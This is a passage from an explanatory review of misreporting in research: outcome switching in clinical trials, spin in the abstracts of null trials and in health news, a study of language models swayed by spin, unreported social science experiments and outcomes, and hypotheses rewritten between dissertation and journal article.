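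Other evidence is harder to explain by carelessness. Chan and colleagues compared outcomes within the same trials and found that the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant results as for nonsignificant ones when the outcomes concerned benefits, and 4.7 times as high when they concerned harms. In the stroke trials, authors with negative findings tended to omit or demote outcomes, while those with positive findings tended to add or promote them. Prieto and colleagues also describe a 2019 study of 389 trials, in which trials with a changed primary outcome reported larger treatment effects than the rest. This comparison is the weakest of the three because the two groups of trials could differ in other ways.

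The interrupted time series are an exception. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether authors gave fuller details of results that favoured the policy under study, and found almost no difference. Authors fully reported 91% of the favourable results and 87% of the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.06 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.53), which is consistent with no bias or a modest bias in either direction. The papers also contained about three unfavourable results for every favourable one, which we would not expect if authors were hiding unfavourable results. But the test covers only results that authors reported in some form. They also dropped 132 outcomes, and the test can't detect bias in which ones they chose to drop.

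COMPare's figure of 87% is a rate of incomplete or undisclosed reporting. The audit did not measure whether discrepancies favored a particular result, so people who quote the figure as the share of trials with biased results are claiming more than the team found.

### Whether authors tell the reader

Nondisclosure is the easiest of these problems to fix, since disclosing a change usually takes a sentence or two. Yet in COMPare, authors identified only about one in seven of their added outcomes as new. The share was 39% in *JAMA* and zero in the *BMJ*, although the *BMJ* published only three trials during the study period.

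Researchers who ran interrupted time series studies did better, explaining 56 of 202 discrepancies. Most of their reasons were practical, such as events that were too rare to analyse or an outcome they judged to be a poor measure of what the policy was meant to do. But the 56 explanations came from only 11 studies, and none was for promoting or demoting an outcome, the kind of change that most affects a paper's main message. If we accept every reason and stop counting the explained changes as discrepancies, the share of outcomes with a discrepancy falls from 52% to 38%.

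### What the editors said

COMPare's letters also tested whether journals would correct the record once somebody had done the checking for them.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported as planned | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
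| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters (40%). *The Lancet* gives readers two weeks to write in about a paper but took an average of 150 days to print COMPare's letters. The *BMJ* published both letters it received online and formally corrected one of the two trials. No journal corrected the outcomes of the other 57 misreported trials.

The *NEJM* had the best record on primary outcomes but published none of the letters. Its editors wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT" and that any interested reader could compare the paper with the protocol and registry entry. Few readers will do so, because the comparison can take up to seven hours. The *NEJM* and *JAMA* also said that they lacked the space to print every planned outcome. Goldacre and colleagues replied that authors had found space for an average of five unplanned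 ones.

The editors of *Annals* made the fullest case against COMPare. They argued that researchers often find that a planned outcome was a poor choice, and that although planning ahead matters, "it is not an altar at which to worship". COMPare replied that it did not object to changes and had coded every declared change as correct. The editors also said that COMPare demanded an exact match of wording and treated registry entries as its gold standard. Both claims were wrong. The team had used registry entries for the five *Annals* trials only because none had a public pre-trial protocol.

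The editors had a better argument when they wrote that they had found no inconsistency that would change how anyone interpreted the trials. COMPare's coding gives all missing secondary outcomes the same weight, even those of little interest, and a trial needed a letter even if its main conclusion was sound. Goldacre and colleagues accept that probably not all misreporting changes a trial's overall finding, but they argue that tolerating it lets misrepresentation through. In the companion paper, they cite systematic review evidence that misreporting does tend to change or exaggerate the finding. Even when a switch is harmless, an editor can only know that by checking it against the plan, and readers can only know that the editor checked if the paper mentions the switch.

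Some of the editors' complaints were about individual codings. The NEJM listed nine supposed errors in two trials, and COMPare rejected all nine. COMPare is not a neutral judge of its own work, but it published every data sheet, so critics who had reason to look for mistakes could check the codings themselves. Feedback on the sheets identified two miscoded outcomes among 756 discrepancies.

*Annals* posted a comment under four of the letters warning readers not to rely on COMPare's assessments and saying the letters did not merit a response. After that, none of the trials' authors addressed whether they had reported their planned outcomes. In April 2016 the journal began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication alongside their trials, a change it said it had planned before COMPare raised its concerns.

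### Misunderstanding or intent

Twenty teams of researchers replied to the 23 published letters, and nearly all of them made inaccurate statements about how to report outcomes. Many of the mistakes look sincere. Three teams apologised for failing to update the registry so that it matched their paper. Updating it would have made matters worse, because the entry would no longer have shown what the researchers had planned. Researchers who understood the purpose of a registry and wanted to hide a switch would be unlikely to apologise for this in a medical journal.

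PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for high blood pressure, made the more sophisticated argument that its analysis plan was fixed before anyone broke the blind. If so, the investigators could not have picked outcomes by looking at which ones favoured a drug, which is a serious defence against a charge of bias. It does not answer COMPare's complaint that the paper failed to tell readers about changes made after the trial began.

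Other replies are harder to explain by ignorance of the rules. One team wrote that its paper made clear that doctor-diagnosed pneumonia was not a primary outcome, but the paper called it the "co-primary outcome". Another blamed the word limit for leaving out full results on two of its three primary outcomes, although the paper included 16 outcomes that were not in the plan. These authors may have been careless or defensive, but we can't tell which from the letters alone.

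Goldacre and colleagues call the statements "inaccurate" for this reason and offer three explanations. The researchers may not have known the rules. They may have known them and tried to deflect criticism, expecting the argument to be short and few readers to follow it. Or they may have had a "motivated misunderstanding", in which they did not quite know the rules and did not want to learn them. The third seems the most plausible for many of the replies, since it explains both the confusion and why it favored the researchers. But a reply written after public criticism is poor evidence of what the researchers were thinking when they chose their outcomes, perhaps years earlier.

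The replies are also a skewed sample. Sixteen of the twenty came from *The Lancet*, and researchers whose trials appeared in the *NEJM* or *JAMA* had no published letter to answer. Only eight of the 58 teams publicly acknowledged a specific discrepancy. One gave the kind of acknowledgment COMPare wanted, writing that it had mistakenly left assisted vaginal delivery out of its analysis plan and had therefore not reported it.

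### A change made in the open

ACTT-1, a trial from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, is an example of a well-handled change of primary outcome. It compared the antiviral drug remdesivir with a placebo in patients hospitalized with Covid-19. The investigators began enrolling patients in February 2020, when doctors knew little about the course of the disease. Their original primary outcome was each patient's condition on day 15, scored on an eight-point scale that ran from being at home with no limits on activity to death.

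Evidence from outside the trial suggested that the illness often lasted longer than the trial team had assumed. This made a single reading on day 15 risky, because the benefit of a drug that sped up recovery might appear before or after that day. On 22 March, when 72 patients had enrolled, the trial's statisticians proposed replacing that reading with the time patients took to recover, measured over 29 days. The statisticians did not know who was taking remdesivir and had seen no outcome data. The team finalised the change on 2 April, before any interim results were available.

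Beigel, Tomashek and colleagues (2020) describe all of this in *Remdesivir for the Treatment of Covid-19*. They also kept the original primary outcome as the key secondary outcome and published its result. The trial favoured remdesivir on both the new and the original primary outcome. Patients recovered in a median of 10 days on the drug and 15 on placebo, and those on the drug also did better on the original measure, the day-15 scale.

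Under COMPare's rules, this would count as correct reporting. An auditor who compared only the first registry entry with the paper's primary outcome would record a switch. Under the rule used for the cohort studies, that switch would count as favouring significance, because the new primary outcome was significant. Any audit that ignores disclosure will count some cases like this one as switches.

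At the end of the project, COMPare itself added two outcomes that were not in its protocol, and the paper discloses this. The first was the number of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome, added for comparison with the 2015 systematic review. The second was the number of trials with a public protocol from before the trial began, added because some editors had told the team that protocols were more reliable than registries. The team found such a protocol for 29 of the 67 trials.

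## Spin in the abstracts of trials with null results

COMPare's method could catch researchers who dropped an inconvenient outcome, but not those who reported every outcome as planned and then described a failure as a success. Catching that requires comparing a paper's wording with its results. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) did this for trials published in a single month, and many later researchers have used its definition of spin.

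In March 2007 the team searched the MEDLINE index of medical articles for randomized trials published in December 2006. They examined 616 reports and kept the 72 that compared separate groups of patients over the same period, clearly identified a primary outcome, and found no significant difference on it (a p-value of 0.05 or more). This restriction makes spin easier to recognise, because any claim that the treatment worked needs some justification other than the primary outcome. But a trial whose researchers had swapped a null primary outcome for a significant one would probably not have qualified, so the sample may leave out some of the worst reporting.

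Two readers appraised each article with a standard form that the team had piloted. They coded each part of the article separately.

| Part of the article | Articles with spin, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| Title | 13 (18%) |
| Abstract, results | 27 (38%) |
| Abstract, conclusions | 42 (58%) |
| Main text, results | 21 (29%) |
| Main text, discussion | 31 (43%) |
| Main text, conclusions | 36 (50%) |

Spin was more common where authors interpreted their results than where they reported them. It was most common in the conclusions of abstracts (95% confidence interval 46% to 70% of abstracts), which many doctors read without reading the full article. In 17 of the 72 abstracts, the conclusion discussed only how effective the treatment was. Reading the whole article would not have protected doctors much from spin, since more than 40% of the articles had it in at least two sections of the main text.

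### One null result, six conclusions

The invented migraine trial from earlier illustrates the main techniques. Suppose patients started with an average of 10 migraine days a month, and after 12 weeks the average was 8.0 on the drug and 8.4 on placebo (p = 0.40). Pain per attack was significantly lower on the drug. The team also looked at six subgroups and found a significant difference in one, women under 40. Dizziness affected 12% of patients on the drug and 7% on placebo, a nonsignificant difference.

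Instead of concluding that the drug did not significantly reduce migraine days, the authors could write any of these.

| Technique | Conclusion of the abstract |
|---|---|
| Emphasise a secondary outcome | "The drug significantly reduced the pain of migraine attacks." |
| Emphasise a subgroup | "Women under 40 had significantly fewer migraine days on the drug." |
| Compare patients with their own starting point | "Patients taking the drug had two fewer migraine days a month." |
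| Treat a nonsignificant difference as no difference | "The drug was as safe as placebo." |
| Use optimistic language | "We saw an encouraging trend towards fewer migraine days." |
| Recommend the treatment anyway | "The drug is a useful new option for people with migraine." |

The first three sentences are literally true, so an editor checking them against the tables would find no errors. But the third omits that patients on placebo also improved, by 1.6 days.

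The most common spin techniques seem to vary by field. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 earlier reports on spin. In several of the reports on null trials, the most common technique was to claim that two treatments were equally good, although the investigators had designed the trial to show that one was better. Researchers who want to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one have to decide in advance how large a shortfall they would accept, then recruit enough patients to rule out a larger one.

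In blood cancer trials, authors more often used optimistic wording. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found that 20 of 71 trials described unfavourable results with phrases such as "encouraging" or "trend toward improvement", and 12 emphasised secondary outcomes. Of the 25 trials with any spin, 11 used more than one technique.

### Rates in later reviews

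Later reviews of null trials have found spin at rates fairly close to what Boutron and colleagues reported in 2010. In *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, Khan and colleagues (2019) reviewed 93 null trials of heart and circulatory treatments. They found spin in 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts, even though the trials appeared in six high-impact journals. In *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025) found spin in the abstracts of 35 of 66 null trials (53%) in allergy and immunology.

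Chiu and colleagues' review also covers studies that are not randomized trials. The table gives the median share of papers with spin across the reports they collected, with the range in brackets.

| Type of study | Abstracts | Main texts |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials with a null primary outcome | 60.5% (40.0–68.1) | 60.3% (35.5–71.4) |
| Randomized trials not selected for null results | 16.3% (9.6–22.9) | 34.5% (18.8–83.3) |
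| Nonrandomized trials | 64.8% (46.1–83.6) | 83.9% (82.1–85.6) |
| Observational studies | 30.7% (23.9–38.6) | 85.6% (one report) |
| Studies of diagnostic tests | No data | 43.7% (31.0–56.5) |
| Systematic reviews and meta-analyses | No data | 26.3% (24.2–28.4) |

Authors seem to use spin more when their main result is null, as one would expect if they use it to rescue disappointing results. But the comparison is rough, because the 16.3% comes from only two measurements and the research teams did not all define spin the same way. Comparing trials with observational studies is even riskier. In studies without random assignment, coders often look for causal language, such as "X increases Y", that the design cannot support. One of the reports found such language in 53% of 128 abstracts. Those authors may have found a real association and overstated it, which is a different fault from hiding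 a null result.

The share of trials with spin also doesn't show how severe the spin is. Several research teams graded conclusions on a scale from the 2010 study, which rates spin as "high" if, for instance, the conclusion expresses no uncertainty, doesn't mention that the primary outcome was nonsignificant, or recommends the treatment for use. On average, 30% of abstracts of null trials (141 of 474) and 22% of main texts (75 of 346) reached this level. So the figure of more than half of null trials containing spin includes many conclusions that lean towards the treatment but still give the reader some warning.

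Chiu and colleagues also asked whether industry sponsorship makes spin more likely, but the evidence was inconclusive. We therefore can't assume that researchers with no product to sell spin their results much less.

### How subjective the coding is

Even among randomized trials with null results, the share of abstracts with spin ranged from 40% to 68% across the five measurements that Chiu and colleagues collected. Authors in some specialties may use more spin than others, or some teams of reviewers may have judged more strictly, but we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

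The definition matters as well as the coder. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* owes its striking title partly to a rule that an abstract contains spin if the authors fail to mention adverse events. They had failed to do so in 90% of the trials. Leaving out harms can mislead patients, but many abstracts would fail this test even if the authors described the treatment's benefits with perfect restraint. (The rate would still be high without it, since the coders also judged that 77% had interpreted nonsignificant primary results too enthusiastically.)

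Of the 34 reports in Chiu and colleagues' review that assessed published papers, 27 used more than one independent coder, and 22 settled disagreements by discussion. *Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions in psychiatry* also describes the coding in the 2010 study as a consensus judgement. The agreed answers don't show how often the coders disagreed at first, or whether another pair would have reached the same answers. Only two of the 34 teams hid the authors, funder or journal from their coders. A coder who expects a drug company to exaggerate may be quicker to find exaggeration in its papers.

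Two independent readers should nearly always agree on whether an abstract gives the result for the primary outcome, or whether the conclusion mentions it. They will agree less often on whether "encouraging" is too strong for a p-value of 0.06 in a small trial, where the data may be compatible with a useful benefit. Spin seems to be common in null trials, but the exact rate depends on who assesses the abstracts. A review that reports the checkable items separately is therefore more useful than one that gives a single total.

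### What spin did to 300 clinicians

*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron, Altman and colleagues, 2014) describes the SPIIN trial, which tested whether spin misleads expert readers. The team chose 30 published abstracts of cancer trials with null primary outcomes and spin in their conclusions, then wrote a version of each without spin. The two versions differed in length by no more than 25 words. The team also removed the names of authors and journals and replaced drug names with labels such as "treatment A" so that readers could not rely on what they already knew.

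The 300 participants were clinicians who had published trials, worked on them as investigators, or reviewed grant applications in France. A web-based system randomly assigned half to read an abstract with spin and half to read one without, and the team did not tell them what the study was testing. The primary outcome was their rating, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely), of how likely treatment A was to benefit patients.

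The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports that clinicians who read the original abstracts gave an average score of 3.6, compared with 2.9 for abstracts rewritten without spin, a difference of 0.71 points (95% CI 0.07 to 1.35, p = 0.030). Spin probably influenced these clinicians, but the effect could be negligible or more than a point. Even with spin, their average score was well below the midpoint of the scale.

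Their other answers are harder to interpret. Clinicians who saw spin rated the trial as less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1), which might mean that some of them noticed something was wrong. But they were also more interested in reading the full article (5.1 against 4.3). Both differences had p-values of about 0.03, and neither would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four secondary outcomes, so they call for the same caution as the result for pain per attack in the migraine trial. Ratings of the study's importance and of the need for another trial did not differ significantly.

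Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, reprint one of the pairs, from a trial of 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The primary outcome was the time until the disease progressed. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of progression in the two groups, was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14). The original abstract's conclusion was that treatment A was "at least as effective" as treatment B and offered patients an additional option. The rewritten conclusion was that treatment A "was not more effective".

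The SPIIN team also added the time until treatment failed and the number of deaths, and removed a result on the share of patients who had benefited. Their experiment therefore measured the combined effect of flattering wording and the selection of results. "Did not prove more effective" would have been safer than the supposedly neutral conclusion, because the interval allows for treatment A reducing the rate of progression by about a quarter.

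### Patients reading the news

Spin in a journal abstract can reach patients through the news, even though most of them will never read the abstract. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, traced 41 trials from abstract to press release to news story. For 16 of the 17 abstracts with spin, the press release and news coverage had the same spin. Only three of the other 24 trials had spin in the press release, and it appeared in the news stories too. Journalists seem mostly to have repeated exaggeration already in their sources. Correcting the abstract might not correct the news story, though, because researchers who exaggerate in an abstract may also help write the press release.

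Boutron, Haneef and colleagues then tested the effect of spin on patients and caregivers in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (2019). They selected 30 widely shared news stories with spin, ten each about laboratory or animal research, early human trials without random assignment, and later randomized trials. They randomly assigned each of 900 members of Inspire, an online health community, to read one story in its original form or rewritten without spin. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

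| Research in the news story | Mean score with spin | Mean score without spin | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0–2.3) |
| Early nonrandomized trials | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0–2.5) |
| Later randomized trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4–3.2) |

These effects are two to three times as large as the one in SPIIN. Boutron and her colleagues suggest that this is because trial researchers are better at interpreting results, and because abstracts contain less spin than news stories and more of the data a reader needs to resist it. The design probably contributed too, because Boutron's team also added cautions to the rewritten stories, for example that fewer than 1% of drugs tested in animals or cell cultures win approval for patients, and changed or cut interviews with experts in 18 of the 30 stories.

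The participants were also unusual. The team invited 80,763 people, and about 1% completed the task. Of those, more than 80% were women, and more than half said they relied on health news to make decisions about their health. Because the researchers assigned the stories at random, the skewed sample does not undermine the comparison between the two versions, but the effect may differ in other groups. No participant had to make a real treatment decision, so we don't know whether a higher score would lead someone to take the drug.

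### Language models reading the same abstracts

Doctors and patients increasingly get summaries of research from language models. Yun and colleagues gave the 30 SPIIN pairs to 22 models and asked them the same five questions the clinicians had answered. The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama, as well as several specialised for medicine.

On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points more beneficial when the abstract contained spin, compared with 0.71 points for clinicians. Every model's ratings shifted more than the clinicians' did. One pair of abstracts reported a null trial of a test for precancerous changes of the cervix. GPT-4o Mini rated the test's benefit at 7 for the version with spin and 3 for the version without.

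The models could often recognise spin when asked directly. On average they classified 67% of the abstracts correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% correctly, and a few models gave every abstract the same label. But even the models that were good at detecting spin rated the treatments much higher when an abstract contained it.

The researchers therefore tried telling the models what to look for:

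- When the prompt stated correctly whether the abstract contained spin, the average shift fell from 3.38 to 1.94 points.
- When the prompt gave the model's own earlier verdict, which was sometimes wrong, the shift fell only to 2.59.
- When the model had to check for spin and then rate the treatment in the same answer, the shift fell to 1.14, which is inside the confidence interval for the clinicians.

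The models also kept the spin when they rewrote the abstracts for a reader with a fifth-grade education. Three models then rated the treatments from these summaries alone, and their ratings were between 2.5 and 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. No human readers rated the summaries, so we can't tell how much the spin would have misled patients.

The gap between models and clinicians may only reflect models using more of the 0-to-10 scale than a cautious doctor would. Some shift may also be correct, because the paired abstracts contain somewhat different facts. The main test used only 30 trials, all in cancer. When Yun and colleagues repeated it with 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, the average shift was smaller, at 1.99 points, and telling a model its own verdict on spin no longer helped. GPT-4o wrote the spin-free versions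 for this second test, which may explain part of the change. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures may not hold for the much stronger models people use now. The finding that a reader can spot spin and still be swayed by it during another task is probably more durable.

### Removing spin at the editing stage

Journals have an obvious chance to remove spin, since editors and reviewers see every paper before readers do. Ghannad, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A randomized trial of an editorial intervention to reduce spin*, tested an attempt to do so in the conclusions of abstracts. The intervention had no significant effect. (They put this in their full title, which is a good example of how to report a null result.)

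The *Drug and Therapeutics Bulletin* accurately called the initiative "unsuccessful". Concluding that editing can't work would overstate the result, since a different or more forceful intervention might succeed. Some editors do press authors harder. In CRTonline's *no spin zone not in cardiology*, a journal editor named Fihn said that he and his fellow editors had several times asked authors to change a weakly positive conclusion to a categorically negative one. But his account doesn't include how often authors complied or how many papers with spin were still published.

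Ordinary peer review looks unreliable as a safeguard against spin. *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* cites an earlier study in which reviewers failed to identify spin in nearly 80% of the papers they assessed, and 15% of reviewers asked authors to add spin to the conclusion of their abstract. Advising authors to be more careful may do little good if a reviewer is also asking them for a more exciting conclusion.

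Timing probably makes the problem worse, because by the time a manuscript reaches a journal, its authors have already decided which finding the paper is about and may have written the title, introduction and discussion to match. Softening one sentence in the abstract doesn't change that decision. A funder who waits until the final report to question a project's claimed benefits is in much the same position as these editors.

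A commitment made before the results exist might work better, but registering a trial doesn't by itself prevent spin. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* examined 78 acupuncture trials with null primary outcomes. The conclusions of the abstracts contained spin in 13 of the 27 trials registered in advance (48%) and 17 of the 26 unregistered ones (65%). With so few trials, the difference could easily be due to chance, and researchers who register early may be more careful anyway. Even if registration accounted for the whole difference, about half of the trials whose primary outcome was publicly named in advance still had spin in their abstracts.

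## Unreported outcomes and rewritten hypotheses in social science

Most social scientists have no drug to sell, so they are a closer comparison than GSK for researchers who mainly want a publication or the next grant. They have also been harder to audit, because no law made them register their studies in advance. Auditors had to work out what researchers had planned to measure from records kept for other purposes, such as a grant programme's list of funded projects, its questionnaires, and doctoral dissertations.

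### Studies that nobody wrote up

The most complete of these records comes from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation. Researchers send TESS proposals for experiments, and if reviewers approve one, a survey company runs it for free on a representative sample of American adults. For example, to test whether a warning about terrorism makes people more willing to accept wiretaps, the company randomly assigns some participants to read the warning and then asks everyone the same questions.

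TESS keeps a public archive of the studies it has run, so researchers can trace even those that never led to a paper. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits traced the 249 experiments run between 2002 and 2012. They searched for papers, then emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they found none. Leaving out seven studies that had appeared as book chapters, they could establish both the results and the publication status of 221.

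The proposals were not public, so the team could not check each result against the original hypotheses and relied instead on how the authors described their findings. A result counted as strong if the data supported all or most of the hypotheses, null if they supported few or none, and mixed otherwise.

| Fate of the study | Null results (48) | Mixed results (82) | Strong results (91) |
|---|---|---|---|
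| Never written up | 65% | 12% | 4% |
| Written up but not published | 15% | 39% | 34% |
| Published | 21% | 49% | 62% |

Researchers often blame journals for the shortage of published null results. But of the 17 null studies that became papers, ten were published (59%), against 56 of the 87 strong ones (64%). The difference is small, and Franco and colleagues found no significant relationship between result and publication among the studies that authors had written up. Most of the null results disappeared before any editor saw them. (Seventeen is a small number, and authors may have written up only the null results they thought a journal would want.)

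Poor quality doesn't explain the pattern well either. Every study had passed peer review before it began, and TESS required samples large enough to detect the expected effect.

Franco and colleagues classified 26 detailed email replies from researchers who had not written up their null results. Fifteen had given up because they thought nobody would publish a null result, even if they found it interesting themselves. Nine had moved on to other projects. The other two had eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples, and readers of those papers would not have known that a better test had found a null result.

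Not publishing a study distorts a body of research in much the same way that omitting an outcome distorts a paper. If five teams test an idea and only the one that succeeds by luck publishes, readers see one success and none of the four failures. Leaving a study unpublished is not outcome switching, though, because there is no report to mislead anyone.

The problem may have eased since. Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, surveyed people who had applied to TESS between late 2012 and early 2018. Their sample included 107 funded projects. Researchers had not written up 28% of those with a nonsignificant main result, down from 65% in the earlier study. The survey also found no sign that journals preferred significant results. Editors eventually accepted 82% of the submitted papers with significant results and 81% of those without. The version published in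 2025, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, concludes that researchers have become substantially less likely to abandon null results.

That fall is probably smaller than it looks. The later survey asked only whether the main hypothesis had reached significance, so it had no "mixed" category. It classified 43% of the funded projects as nonsignificant, about twice the 22% that Franco and colleagues classified as null, which suggests that the later null group included many results they would have called mixed. Researchers had written up nearly all the mixed results in the earlier study. If we add all of those to the earlier null group, the share never written up drops from 65% to 32%, and little of the fall remains. The comparable figure lies somewhere between the two.

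The later survey also covered applicants whom TESS had rejected but who ran their experiments anyway, usually on cheaper samples. They did not write up 41% of their nonsignificant results, compared with 13% of their significant ones. Researchers who win a competitive grant may feel more obliged to write something up, or may have better data.

### Conditions and outcomes missing from the paper

TESS published its questionnaires, so researchers could also look for results missing from the published papers. In *Underreporting in Political Science Survey Experiments*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2015) counted the experimental conditions in each questionnaire, meaning the different versions participants could receive. They also counted the outcomes, meaning the later questions whose answers the experimental text might plausibly change. Then they checked which of these conditions and outcomes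 the published article mentioned.

About 30% of the papers left out at least one condition and about 60% left out at least one outcome. Only about a fifth reported everything.

Unlike a plan, a questionnaire doesn't record which questions the researchers considered important or what they expected to find. Franco and colleagues respond that researchers using a TESS survey have to trade the number of questions against the number of participants, so they are unlikely to include a question they don't intend to use.

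The online appendix to *Underreporting in Political Science Survey Experiments* demonstrates the method on a paper by Malhotra himself, written with Elizabeth Popp in 2012. Of the four groups in their experiment, one received no information about terrorism, one read an estimate of the chance of an attack, and two saw the government's colour-coded alert system set to yellow or red. The article mentioned only the first two. It reported four of the questionnaire's 11 outcomes: support for wiretaps, for giving investigators library records, for limits on liquids in aircraft cabins, and for an attack on Iran. It did not mention a fifth policy question, about a fence on the Mexican border.

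This example also shows how the count can exaggerate. One of the 11 questions went only to the control group and another only to the other three groups, so neither could be used to compare people who received a warning with people who did not. Others asked how worried participants were about an attack, which Malhotra and Popp may have included to check that the warning had registered. Leaving out two of the four conditions is harder to excuse, since a reader would want to know that the researchers had tried other kinds of warning.

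In 2016 the same team applied the method to 32 psychology studies from TESS and found slightly more underreporting. Researchers left out at least one condition in 41% of the papers and at least one outcome in 72%. Eight of the 32 papers reported every condition and outcome. On average, the questionnaires had 15.4 outcomes and the papers reported 10.4.

The usual defence is lack of space, which *NEJM* and *JAMA* also gave to COMPare. That may well explain why authors cut five outcomes, but if it were the only reason, the missing outcomes should look much like the reported ones. TESS also released the data, so the team could run the missing tests for 17 of the studies. The median p-value was 0.02 for the reported tests and 0.35 for the unreported ones. About two thirds of the reported tests were significant, compared with about a quarter of the unreported ones, and the reported effects were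 roughly twice as large. The pattern held when the team compared tests within the same study.

A better defence is that some questions didn't work. If participants misunderstand a question, their answers will be noisy, the p-value will probably be high, and the researcher will have a good reason to drop the question. That could account for some of the difference, but researchers could say so in one sentence, and an online appendix has no page limit. We also can't be sure that they ever ran the missing tests. Some may have glanced at the averages, seen nothing interesting and moved on without thinking of this as hiding a result.

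Even if researchers dropped outcomes without regard to the results, readers would undercount the tests. In these papers the undercount is the smaller problem, since a Bonferroni correction for 15 outcomes requires a p-value of about 0.003, compared with 0.005 for ten. The larger problem is choosing which ten to report by their results, because no correction based on the published tests can undo it.

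### From dissertation to journal article

Both TESS comparisons can detect missing outcomes but not rewritten hypotheses, because questionnaires don't include hypotheses. Doctoral dissertations in the social sciences usually include numbered hypotheses, and students often turn their dissertations into journal articles later.

In *The Chrysalis Effect*, Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues traced 142 dissertations in management and applied psychology to the published articles that came from them. The title refers to the way ugly initial results turned into beautiful articles.

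| | Dissertations | Journal articles |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | 1,978 | 978 |
| Statistically significant | 889 (45%) | 645 (66%) |
| Supported for each unsupported hypothesis | 0.82 | 1.94 |

The average dissertation therefore tested about 14 hypotheses and found support for six, while the average article tested about seven and found support for four or five. The student's theory looks much better in the article, even though the dissertation found support for more of its predictions.

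The authors dropped nonsignificant hypotheses, added significant ones, reversed the predicted direction of others, and altered the data. The articles contained only 978 hypotheses, some of them new, so at least 1,000 of the original hypotheses, more than half, must have disappeared.

One reader defended this in a comment on *The Chrysalis Effect* (2014), a Retraction Watch post about the study. The reader argued that a dissertation rarely fits into an article, so authors must choose what to include, and it makes sense to choose the results that seem most important.

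Authors do have to cut, and a student might split a dissertation into several articles, so a hypothesis missing from one could appear in another. But a lack of space can't explain why authors added hypotheses or reversed predictions. And if authors consider a result important because it is statistically significant, selecting by importance means selecting by result. They could avoid most of the damage by writing that the dissertation tested 14 hypotheses, that eight were unsupported, and that the article discusses the rest.

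A dissertation is also a weaker record than a trial registry, because students write most of it after they have seen the data. Another commenter noted that dissertations may have a chrysalis effect of their own. If students removed some failed hypotheses before submitting, comparing dissertations with articles understates how much changed between the original plan and the published paper.

Kepes, Keener and colleagues (2022), in *Questionable Research Practices Among Researchers in the Most Research-Productive Management Programs*, repeated the comparison for researchers from ten leading management programmes. Again, unsupported hypotheses were more likely to be dropped. Changes to the sample size or to the covariates, the background factors that an analysis adjusts for, were associated with unsupported hypotheses becoming supported. For example, a researcher can adjust for firm size using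 employees, assets or sales, and each may give a different p-value. Articles in prestigious journals had a higher share of hypotheses that researchers appeared to have written after seeing the results.

Kepes and colleagues call these hypotheses "potentially" HARKed because a hypothesis missing from the dissertation might still have come from somewhere other than the data, such as a new theory the authors had read or a reviewer's suggestion. They say editors and reviewers occasionally ask authors to change or drop unsupported hypotheses.

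This complicates the finding that TESS researchers met no bias once they submitted their papers. Those studies recorded whether a journal accepted a paper, but not what the authors had to change first. A journal could accept null and significant results equally often and still press authors to revise their hypotheses during review. If journals published their reviews, we could easily find out how often this happens. Readers are just as misled about what the researchers expected when a journal prompted the change, even if the authors deserve less of the blame.

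### When a late hypothesis does harm

The commenters under the Retraction Watch post also argued about whether rewriting a hypothesis matters. One wrote that the data stay the same whatever the authors expected, so authors should present their work in the clearest order rather than the order in which it happened. Another replied that the statistics change if the authors picked their hypothesis from 20 comparisons.

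Philosophers have had a version of this argument since at least 1843, when John Stuart Mill claimed that predicting a fact in advance was more impressive psychologically but no better as evidence than explaining it afterwards. Mark Rubin, the psychologist who rejected Kerr's list of costs, offers the most developed modern defence in *When Does HARKing Hurt?* (2017). He separates three practices that people usually lump together:

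- building a new hypothesis from the results and presenting it as a prediction;
- finding an existing hypothesis in the literature after seeing the results and presenting that as a prediction;
- leaving out a hypothesis that the results failed to support.

Rubin argues that each practice can be harmful or fairly harmless, depending on the circumstances. The second is the easiest to defend. Suppose a student finds that anxious employees take fewer risks, then discovers a 1990 theory that predicts exactly this and presents it as her starting hypothesis. Nobody built the theory to fit her data, so her data can count as a real test of it. She has misled readers about her own thinking, but that isn't evidence about employees, so the theory deserves the same credit for its prediction whether or not she had read it beforehand.

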